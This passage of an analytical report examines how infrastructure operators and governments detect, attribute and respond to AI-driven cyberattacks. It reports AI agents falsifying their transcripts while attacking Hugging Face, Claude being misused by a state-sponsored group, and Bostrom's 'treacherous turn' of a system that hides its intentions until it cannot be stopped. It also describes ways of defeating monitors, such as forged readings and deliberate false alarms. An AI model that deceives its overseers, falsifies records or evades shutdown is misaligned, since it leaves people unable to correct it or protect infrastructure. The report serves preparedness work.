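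The developer of an AI model may have the best view of what it is doing, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, staff can examine customers' requests and what the model does in response. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 targets, in which Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The group had posed to Claude as a security firm running defensive tests, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Telling a test from an attack is hard for developers too, as OpenAI's missed signals of May 2026 illustrate. Developers also can't monitor an open-weight model that an attacker runs on private machines.

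### How long detection takes

Most of the measured times come from companies that sell protection against the intrusions they measure. Mandiant publishes the median dwell time each year. CrowdStrike (2026) publishes the average breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. For operational technology, Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports detection times from the SANS survey. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) summarises a study in which Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory examined past attacks.

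| Measure | Result | Sample | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time (Mandiant) | 14 days in 2025, 11 in 2024 | Break-ins Mandiant investigated, in more than 16 industries | Investigation and security services, as part of Google Cloud |
| Median dwell time, espionage only (Mandiant) | 122 days | A subset of the same cases | The same |
| Average breakout time (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes in 2025; fastest 27 seconds | Criminal intrusions CrowdStrike observed | Detection software |
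| Industrial incidents caught within 24 hours (SANS, in Help Net Security) | 41% in 2026, over half in 2025 | 696 practitioners, about 240 of whom had an incident | Security training |
| Average dwell time in the early phase of an industrial attack (in Help Net Security) | 185 days | 27 publicly disclosed incidents, 2000–2022 | Firewalls (Palo Alto Networks) and industrial equipment (Siemens) |

None of these figures measures how long detection takes. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move beyond the first machine, so a defender has about half an hour to raise the alarm if the intrusion is to be confined to that machine. CrowdStrike says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average breakout time of about 48 minutes that year.

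Neither apparent slowdown is firm evidence that defenders got worse. Mandiant links its longer median to espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities, both of which are designed to last. Over the same year, the share of victims who found the intruder themselves rose from 43% to 52%. The drop in the SANS figure may be partly due to chance. The 2025 survey had just over 330 respondents (SANS, 2025), and only about 70 can have had an incident, so a difference of about ten points is within the margin of error.

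A more serious weakness is that the figures exclude intrusions nobody has found. Mandiant's median also excludes victims who never hired the company, and ransomware attacks lower it because the ransom note reveals the intrusion. The median for espionage, 122 days, is therefore the better guide to an intruder that tries to stay in a network, though it is probably still too low.

The study of 27 industrial attacks found an average of 430 early signs per incident, and the researchers classed 205 of those as highly perceivable. These counts are weak evidence that the staff on duty were at fault, because the researchers knew which plants had been attacked, while the staff saw the signs among all the harmless oddities of an ordinary week.

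Late detection also leaves responders with less evidence. Espionage groups like to hide in routers and similar devices, which usually cannot run detection software (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). In cases involving BRICKSTORM, one tool they use on these devices, Mandiant found that intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. The baseline for US federal agencies is one year (Help Net Security, *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, 2026), which is still four weeks short of that average. If the logs no longer show how an intruder got in, responders cannot be sure that they have shut it out.

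### Volt Typhoon, SolarWinds and Stuxnet

In May 2023, Microsoft and government agencies from five countries exposed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had been inside some victims' office networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a future crisis.

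The best-documented victim is a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies electricity and water. According to Dragos, which investigated, the intruders had access to its systems for more than 300 days in 2023. The utility learned of them that November, when the FBI called. Customers never lost service, so the response time measured by lost service was zero, but the intruders had ten months to copy information about how the utility ran its equipment.

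Detection was slow because the group used tools already on its victims' systems and damaged nothing, so the only sign was slightly unusual activity on an employee's account. Each victim also saw only the part of the campaign that affected it. The problem continues. In October 2026 the CISA official Chris Butera said that actors affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026). The National CIO Review's *Cyber Security Byte Friday May 8th 2026* (2026) reports that CISA's guidance for operators now assumes that attackers may already be in the operational technology before a crisis begins.

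SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders were inside SolarWinds' network by September 2019. From late March 2020 the company unknowingly sent customers an update that contained the intruders' code, and up to 18,000 of them installed it. The intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, about eight and a half months after the first tampered update, while investigating a break-in to its own network. It had discovered that break-in because someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

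Nobody caught the code sooner because it came from a trusted supplier, inside a network-monitoring product. Customers expected to see traffic from Orion to the rest of the network. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Department of Justice had noticed strange traffic from its copy of Orion in late May 2020. The department called in Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, and asked SolarWinds, but nobody worked out what was wrong, and the code went undetected for six more months. If an AI system tampered with software that many utilities share, each utility might likewise see one puzzling sign and explain it away.

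Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges are tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Every few weeks, for less than an hour, the worm ran them too fast or too slow while showing the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

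The versions that attacked the centrifuges' speed were in circulation by June 2009. A small antivirus firm in Belarus found the worm a year later, while helping a customer in Iran whose computers kept restarting. Analysts took roughly five more months to establish what the worm did to the centrifuges. The operators could see that centrifuges were failing, but that design often failed anyway, and their screens showed nothing unusual because every reading reached them through computers that the worm controlled.

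A physical reading is therefore reliable only if it reaches the operator unaltered. A gauge on the pipe, or a vibration sensor with its own wiring and display, would still have given correct readings at Natanz. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Iran-affiliated attackers have since tried to alter the data on operators' screens at American infrastructure sites. In a separate campaign, attackers used AI to help write malware for industrial controllers and disguised it as monitoring tools, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

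### The alerts of November 2026

The AI-driven attacks that agencies have seen so far are much noisier than any of these. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned of ARTEX, a free tool that connects AI agents to any language model the user chooses and has them carry out an intrusion with little human input. Criminals and others had used it since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that these were the fastest cases and that the FBI gave no average. The FBI added that ARTEX's heavy traffic may set off alarms, but that defenders then have little time to coordinate.

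CISA followed on 30 November with an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", its term for ARTEX and similar tools. It said it had observed and responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not disclose the number of incidents or which federal agencies were affected, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the victims are infrastructure operators. CISA believes the tools exploit the same weaknesses by the same methods as before, but faster and against more targets.

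It advises organisations to reduce their exposure by taking equipment off the internet, fixing the most dangerous flaws first, and dividing their networks. To detect intruders, they should collect logs on a separate platform that an attacker cannot alter, and watch for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. They should also rehearse their response and name in advance the people who may order containment.

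Fast, methodical agents are also easy to lure. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre recommends decoys, which are fake machines and files that no honest user would touch, so any contact with them is suspicious. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports this advice and a caution from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that decoys will have to change as the tools do. Decoys have already worked at least once, when Amazon's recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

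### Would a misaligned system show itself?

An intruder who needs only a few hours to steal data can risk being noticed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI system that would have reason to hide its intentions for much longer. A capable misaligned system would understand that humans will switch it off if it misbehaves, so it would cooperate until they could no longer stop it. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

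If he is right, we can learn almost nothing about the dangerous case from short detection times for ARTEX. The detection stage might even be very short, because everyone would notice the first harmful action, but by then the system would have made itself impossible to stop. Volt Typhoon shows that humans can wait inside infrastructure for years, and an AI system would not need to be paid or relieved. US officials already expect AI to help intruders move faster, and the White House budget office wrote in a 2026 memo that it can also help them stay undetected "over a substantial period of time", according to Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026).

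The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, expects something more gradual. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to foresee attacks, in which analysts decide beforehand what signs would precede the event and then look for them. It proposes seven:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulating people
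- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

According to IST, all seven have already appeared in experiments or in deployed products. IST sorts the evidence into warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 when corrective measures no longer work. Ritika Verma, a co-author of the report, explains in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

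The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different systems. Bostrom's concerns a single system that is already good at hiding, while IST's is mostly about the many weaker systems that come first, some of which will try to hide and fail. IST's argument depends on AI systems trying to hide before they are good at it, and the events of 2026 suggest that they do. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts but left a message board full of evidence.

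IST's lower levels, however, depend largely on how often people observe incidents, so a system that hides well keeps the level low. The July attack is also hard to classify. It arguably met three of the four criteria for level 4, since several indicators came together, the agents concealed some of their actions, and they did measurable harm. But OpenAI could still switch the agents off, which puts the attack at level 3 by Verma's test.

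Loss of control may also be so gradual that nobody notices in time, which Mariami Tkeshelashvili, another co-author, considers the most dangerous scenario. For the next few years, early warning signs still seem more likely, as IST expects. But they will mostly appear at AI developers and in laboratories, where a water company cannot see them. The company will benefit only if developers recognise the signs and pass them on, which OpenAI was slow to do in 2026.

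### AI for defenders and the cost of a false alarm

AI also helps people look for intruders, as it did at Hugging Face in July, and it could save them a lot of time. MeriTalk reports that two-thirds of security teams lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools. The figure comes from Elastic, a software company that sells products meant to fix this problem.

Industrial operators have been slow to adopt AI for detecting threats. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey, sponsored by two security vendors, in which 34% of respondents said they used AI to detect threats in operational technology, but only 8% had deployed it for several security tasks. Respondents to SANS's survey on AI threats named a lack of skills and doubts about whether they could trust the technology as the main obstacles. Those doubts are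 reasonable, and CISA's logging guidance treats an AI system's output as an interpretation that staff must check against the original records.

Mistakes also hurt the attacker less than the defender. An AI agent that tries a thousand passwords needs only one to work, but a monitor that is wrong once in a thousand times may do more harm than good if someone shuts down a power station each time it raises an alarm.

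Suppose a hypothetical country has 500 plants, each with an AI monitor that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about once in 14 months. The country then has 438 false alarms a year. If there are also two real attacks a year and the monitors catch both, one alarm in 220 is real. If a shutdown costs $1 million and prevents $50 million of damage when the attack is real, it is worth ordering only if the chance of a real attack exceeds one in 50. Shutting down at every alarm would therefore be a bad policy, even with these fairly good monitors.

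If a second check dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps both real ones, 24 alarms remain and one in 12 is real, which is enough to justify a shutdown. But the second check has to be independent of the first. Two monitors built on the same AI model may make the same mistakes, and a compromised computer can falsify both readings if both pass through it. The check also takes time. If a technician needs an hour to drive out and read a gauge, an average criminal intruder will have reached a second machine before the technician arrives.

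Operators can partly solve this problem by matching the first step to the strength of the evidence. Cutting a plant's remote connections for an hour might cost $10,000 and prevent half the damage, which would make it worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is better than one in 2,500. After the first alarm, that chance is one in 220, well above the threshold. Staff can then check the gauges while the intruder is cut off from outside, though disconnecting does little against an AI system already running inside the plant.

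An adversary could exploit even a well-designed rule by setting off alarms on purpose. Each unnecessary shutdown would cause some of the disruption the adversary wants, and after several, staff would start to doubt the monitor. For now, AI seems to speed up attackers more than defenders of operational technology, because both can search faster but defenders must still correctly identify a threat before switching anything off.

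## Establishing the cause and authorising action

Once staff have confirmed that an alarm is real, how much more they need to find out before acting depends on what they want to do. They can cancel a stolen password without knowing who stole it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. They must know whose model it is before they can have the developer switch it off. A government that wants to retaliate must know which state, if any, gave the orders. Establishing this can take months, and a mistake could start a war.

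### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, rehearsed this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official among 12 participants, while all 11 in the fourth were officials.

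At the start of the game, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must advise the president. In the second turn, a week later in game time, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

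The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. If it mobilised against China by mistake, China would then have little reason to open its networks to American investigators.

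The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

They also looked for actions that made sense whatever the cause, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The term slightly overstates the case, since isolating a healthy data centre would cut off the hospitals and shops that rely on it. But its owners could reconnect it within days, while a military confrontation might be harder to call off.

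The exercise provides no evidence about how fast a real government would act. The designers wrote the week between attack and attribution into the scenario. They also had experts present the cause as established, when a real president would more likely hear that the agencies leaned towards one explanation and disagreed about the rest. A tabletop discussion also leaves out most of what takes time, such as lawyers checking an order, a company disputing it, or officials trying to reach an engineer.

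### How long governments take to name an attacker

Nearly all the measured attribution times come from cyberattacks that people carried out, so they apply to AI systems only by analogy. One of the fastest attributions followed an attack on Sony Pictures, the American film studio. On 24 November 2014, hackers wiped data from thousands of its computers, and later published its internal documents. Sony called in the FBI within hours. On 16 December the hackers threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, and the next day Sony cancelled the film's release. On 19 December, 25 days after the attack, the FBI publicly blamed the North Korean government. President Obama announced sanctions two weeks later. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer in September 2018, almost four years after the attack.

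Earlier spying probably contributed a lot to the speed. The *New York Times* reported in January 2015 that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Because the FBI could not reveal much of what it knew, several security specialists doubted its conclusion, and some suspected a former employee. The 2018 charges set out far more evidence. Investigators would have no such earlier intelligence on an unknown AI system unless its developer had kept good logs.

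Sony took its network offline at once and cancelled the film's release two days before the FBI attributed the attack. It later reversed the cancellation and showed the film in some cinemas at Christmas.

The table gives the corresponding times for other well-known attacks, based on the dates of official announcements. For intrusions that stayed secret at first, the count starts when they became public.

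| Attack | Count starts | Public attribution | Named as responsible | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline (US fuel) | 7 May 2021 | 10 May 2021 | DarkSide, a criminal group | 3 |
| Viasat (satellite internet) | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 | Russia | 75 |
| Democratic National Committee | 14 June 2016 | 7 October 2016 | Russia | 115 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | Russia | 123 |
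| Microsoft Exchange (email servers) | 2 March 2021 | 19 July 2021 | China | 139 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017 | North Korea | 221 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 | Russia | 233 |
| Winter Olympics, South Korea | 9 February 2018 | 19 October 2020 | Russia | 983 |

With Sony included, the median is 123 days. This covers only the cases that governments attributed, so the true typical delay is longer. The Colonial Pipeline case was quick because the criminals wanted a ransom and had announced themselves.

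Public attribution usually comes well after investigators are privately confident. CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence services for the intrusion at the Democratic National Committee on the day the public learned of it, and Microsoft named a Chinese state-sponsored group on the day it disclosed the attacks on Exchange. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2017 that the National Security Agency had already linked the WannaCry attack to North Korea with moderate confidence, six months before the White House publicly blamed North Korea. Governments delay attribution to protect their sources, win allies' support and prepare sanctions.

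The attribution stage ends when responders know enough to act, so the table overstates its length. The companies' same-day findings understate it, at least for retaliation, because a firm that recognises a hacking group has not shown who gave the order. A president would also need to persuade other countries. Chatham House, the British think tank, recommends that allies investigate and attribute a crisis jointly, and cites the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 as an example of what happens when they cannot agree.

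An adversary can also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to North Korea. The security firm Kaspersky showed within a month that the traces were forged, but the American and British governments took more than two and a half years to formally blame Russian military intelligence. Published investigations would show an AI system which traces analysts look for.

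In the best measured case involving AI agents, in July 2026, nine days passed between the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own. If an open-weight model were running on rented computers, investigators could identify the model without learning who, if anyone, was operating it.

### Who may order what

In the United States, the strongest powers depend partly on the cause of the emergency. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close or take over radio stations, arguably including mobile-phone masts, after proclaiming almost any kind of national emergency. The president can do the same to wire communications, such as the cables that carry most internet traffic, only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. An attack by a foreign state's AI system might meet that test, but an attack by a misaligned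 system acting for nobody probably would not, even if it did the same damage. Lawyers also dispute how far the 1934 wording covers the internet.

For electricity, section 215A of the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order emergency measures without notice or a hearing, once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing. Each order lasts up to 15 days and is renewable. The definition of such an emergency covers physical attacks, geomagnetic storms and any "malicious act using electronic communication". Lawyers could spend a day arguing over whether a misaligned AI system can act maliciously, and the grid could fail before they settle it. Engineers need not always wait for the answer, because the regional coordinators who keep the grid stable can order utilities to disconnect customers at any time to prevent a collapse.

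In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency by its effects, whatever the cause. The definition includes any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting supplies of food, water, energy or money. The government can then make temporary regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament. These normally require an order from the King in council, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would risk serious damage. They lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. This effects-based definition suits an AI emergency better, since ministers could act while the cause was still in dispute. But ministers have never used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

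In the European Union, the authority to close a network or a power station rests mainly with the member states. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. That procedure is meant for regulating products and sets no timetable in hours.

China's system is the most explicit about AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines of September 2025 apply the same phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The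 Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to restrict communications across a whole region during a major incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. On paper, the legal part of a Chinese decision to stop an AI system could therefore be very short. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider the measures for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because most existing rules concern harmful content and ordinary security.

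Officials can use these powers only if somebody tells them what is happening. The deadlines for telling them range from an hour to more than two weeks. The European deadlines for AI models, California's 24-hour rule and New York's deadline come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come directly from the rules.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid standard CIP-008 | Grid operators | 1 hour | When the operator classes the event as reportable |
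| China's incident-reporting measures, 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour for serious incidents | On discovery |
| EU NIS2 directive | Essential and important services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | On becoming aware |
| UK network security regulations, 2018 | Operators of essential services | 72 hours | On becoming aware |
| California SB 53 | Large AI developers | 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, otherwise 15 days | On discovery |
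| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large AI developers | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 5 days for serious security breaches | When the developer learns that its model was involved |

All the reporting periods start late. Under the European code, a developer in OpenAI's position would have had five days to report from 20 July, when it recognised the agents as its own, although the attack had ended a week earlier. The message board that its staff noticed in May would probably not have started a reporting period, because it had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

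The reports also go to different places. A grid operator in California notifies the electricity industry's information centre and the federal cybersecurity agency, while an AI developer in the same state notifies the Office of Emergency Services. The operator would know which equipment had failed and the developer would know which model was misbehaving, but none of these rules requires anyone to compare the two reports. In July 2026, that comparison identified the attacker. SB 53 also does not give California the authority to order a model switched off.

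### No agreed trigger for an AI emergency

A reporting deadline sets when a company must inform the government, but not when the government should stop gathering information and treat the matter as an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

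Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, pointed out that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not mention risks from AI. They recommended written triggers, regular drills, an emergency unit, and a clear statement of which agency does what. They also wanted a hotline for worried employees at AI companies, with staff who could recognise an AI emergency. China's four levels of severity come closest to a national trigger, though Chinese regulators wrote them for companies that run AI services, not for a government facing a system that has escaped from a company.

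Chatham House proposes powers that activate automatically when conditions fixed in advance are met. Officials could then demand data, restrict operations temporarily and contact other governments, subject to the courts and to transparency rules. The conditions are hard to choose. If they include the cause, the powers may be delayed for months while officials establish it. Conditions based on damage, such as a number of cities losing power, are easy to verify but are met late. A condition based on behaviour looks more promising. For example, the powers could activate when an AI system is acting on other people's computers without permission and its developer has not stopped it within an hour. Outsiders could verify this only with the developer's cooperation, so it would need an alternative based on damage for cases in which the developer is unknown or says nothing. OpenAI's new rule on pausing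 after severe alerts is similar but applies only within the company.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The RAND players wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI system, and the US and Chinese governments have since agreed to create something like one. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), published a few days before the agreement, describes the American proposal as a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security.

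Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover an American model loose in Chinese networks, but it might not cover an attack by an unidentified system, which is what the players faced in the opening turn. Neither government had said by 17 November who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

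Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings, but it would also produce a great many if AI agents keep breaking into systems as often as they did in 2026. Triolo added that each government would have to make its own companies report incidents before it could tell the other about them.

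A channel also works only while both sides are willing to use it. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officers from both countries discussed crisis communication again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. It was probably the fourth overall and the first since the September summit.

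Even a basic communication channel between states could help in the case that worried the RAND players most. A state might prevent a mobilisation by telling the other side, "This is ours, it is not an attack, and here is how to block it." But the other side would have to believe the message, and a state that really had attacked would send the same one. Technical details that the recipient can check, such as the network addresses an escaped system is using, would be more convincing than assurances.

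### Decisions in minutes on 11 September 2001

During the hijackings of 11 September 2001, officials had to decide within minutes whether to use force. The 9/11 Commission reconstructed the sequence of events from tapes and logs, and its 2004 report gives these times for the four aircraft, all in New York time. The "air defenders" here are the military unit responsible for the skies over the north-eastern United States.

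| Flight | Hijacked at about | Air defenders told | Crashed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 08:14 | 08:38 | 08:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 08:42–08:46 | 09:03 | 09:03 | None |
| American 77 | 08:51–08:54 | 09:34, as missing | 09:37 | 1 or 2 minutes, for an unidentified aircraft near Washington |
| United 93 | 09:28 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

Procedure required requests for fighters to go through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic control, and then through the Pentagon. Air defenders had nine minutes' warning of American 11, the longest of the day, only because controllers in Boston ignored this procedure and telephoned them directly. For United 93, staff followed the chain of command. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 09:34. At 09:49 an official at the FAA's command centre asked headquarters about sending fighters, and said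 "that's a decision somebody's gonna have to make probably in the next ten minutes". Nobody at headquarters had made the decision when the aircraft crashed 14 minutes later, after passengers had fought the hijackers.

On 11 September 2001, the president and the defence secretary had the authority to order an airliner shot down. Vice President Cheney gave the order from a White House shelter between 10:10 and 10:15. He and President Bush said that the president had already approved it in an earlier call, but the 9/11 Commission found no documentary evidence of that call. The order reached the air defenders at 10:31, after all four aircraft had crashed. They did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The Commission estimated that if United 93 had stayed in the air, it would probably have reached Washington before 10:23.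 At 10:38, other fighters took off from a base near Washington with permission to fire, at the request of the Secret Service and outside the military chain of command, so for a time pilots over the city were flying under different rules.

Clearing civil airspace went much better. The FAA's command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide at 09:25. At 09:42 staff there learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and soon afterwards Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 did so without an accident. According to the FAA, the skies were clear of civil traffic shortly after noon, roughly two and a half hours after the order.

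Sliney could act quickly because he ran the system he was stopping. He did not need to know who the hijackers were or which aircraft they held, and every controller and pilot already knew how to land a plane. If he had been wrong, passengers would have been stranded for a day. The shoot-down order, by contrast, required someone to pick out one aircraft and accept the deaths of everyone on board. Most infrastructure operators are in Sliney's position with their own equipment, though few have a standard procedure as well practised as landing.

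### Authority given in advance

Letting people lower down decide can speed up a slow chain of command. Colonial Pipeline had given supervisors the authority to order a shutdown before criminals attacked it in May 2021. Its chief executive told Congress that an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. and a supervisor ordered the shutdown at 5:55. Staff had stopped the whole pipeline by 6:10. The decision took about an hour, with no need for a minister's approval, and the shutdown took 15 minutes.

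But people who can act on their own can also act on a mistake. At about 10:30 on 11 September, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was only miles away, and Cheney again authorised fighters to shoot it down. The aircraft was a medical helicopter, and the delay that made the earlier order useless may have saved its crew.

Iranian air defenders made the same kind of mistake with no such delay. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, they shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, a junior operator took the aircraft for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors because communications had failed, and had ten seconds to decide whether to fire. Officials had had hours to consider closing Iran's airspace as a precaution, but they left it open.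 Communications might also fail in an AI attack. In one of the RAND runs, players warned that a rogue system would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Such a system could forge orders as well as block them.

A junior official should need less evidence to act when a senior official would take longer to decide. Suppose a dispatcher can disconnect a freight network before a minister decides, and the minister would always learn the truth before deciding. Disconnecting costs $6 million if the alarm is false and, if it is real, prevents $1 million of damage for each hour gained. The dispatcher should disconnect if the chance of a real attack exceeds 20% when the minister needs 24 hours, but only if it exceeds about 86% when the minister needs one hour. A government that dislikes delegating can therefore get some of the same benefit by making its senior officials easier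 to reach.

Permission does not guarantee action, either. During the North American blackout of August 2003, grid operators in Ohio had the authority to cut off customers around Cleveland and Akron. The official US–Canadian investigation concluded that, once the danger was apparent, only a large enough cut might have averted the wider blackout, though it may already have been too late. Nobody ordered the cut, and some 50 million people lost power. An operator who expects to be sacked for a needless shutdown, but excused for a blackout that spread from somewhere else, will tend to wait rather than cut off customers on a suspicion.

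The people closest to the equipment should be able to take reversible steps, while irreversible ones should be left to senior decision-makers. A plant manager should be able to cut outside connections or switch to manual fallback without asking permission, and should have a written promise that an honest mistake will not lead to dismissal. Operators can install an automatic cut-off for steps that must happen faster than a person can decide. Shutting down a regional grid should require more senior authority, because restarting it is slow and some patients depend on electricity to stay alive. A named official on duty can make that decision if the law authorises it in advance. The use of force against another country should wait for attribution, even if that takes a long time.

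The United States and China seem to agree on part of this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the commitment appears in no written statement from the talks. The commitment would not prevent a utility from disconnecting its own equipment automatically, and it would not have saved the Ukrainian airliner, because a person decided to fire.

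## Shutting down affected infrastructure and restoring it

An official with the authority to act still has to decide what to switch off. A water company can disconnect its pumps from an AI system in a foreign data centre, but that does not stop the system from attacking others, just as shutting OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face did not stop them.

### The choice of measure

Isolating a site is the mildest measure that does much good. Staff disconnect the plant from the office network, suppliers and the internet, while its own controllers keep the pumps running. This takes minutes if they know where every connection is. Most plants can manage for a day or two without remote support, but a warehouse needs data from carriers and customs before goods may leave, so isolating it is almost the same as closing it.

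If the AI system is already inside the plant's control computers, staff can set each pump or circuit breaker to ignore remote commands and operate it by hand. This manual fallback keeps the service running if the equipment still has hand controls and the company has enough people who can use them.

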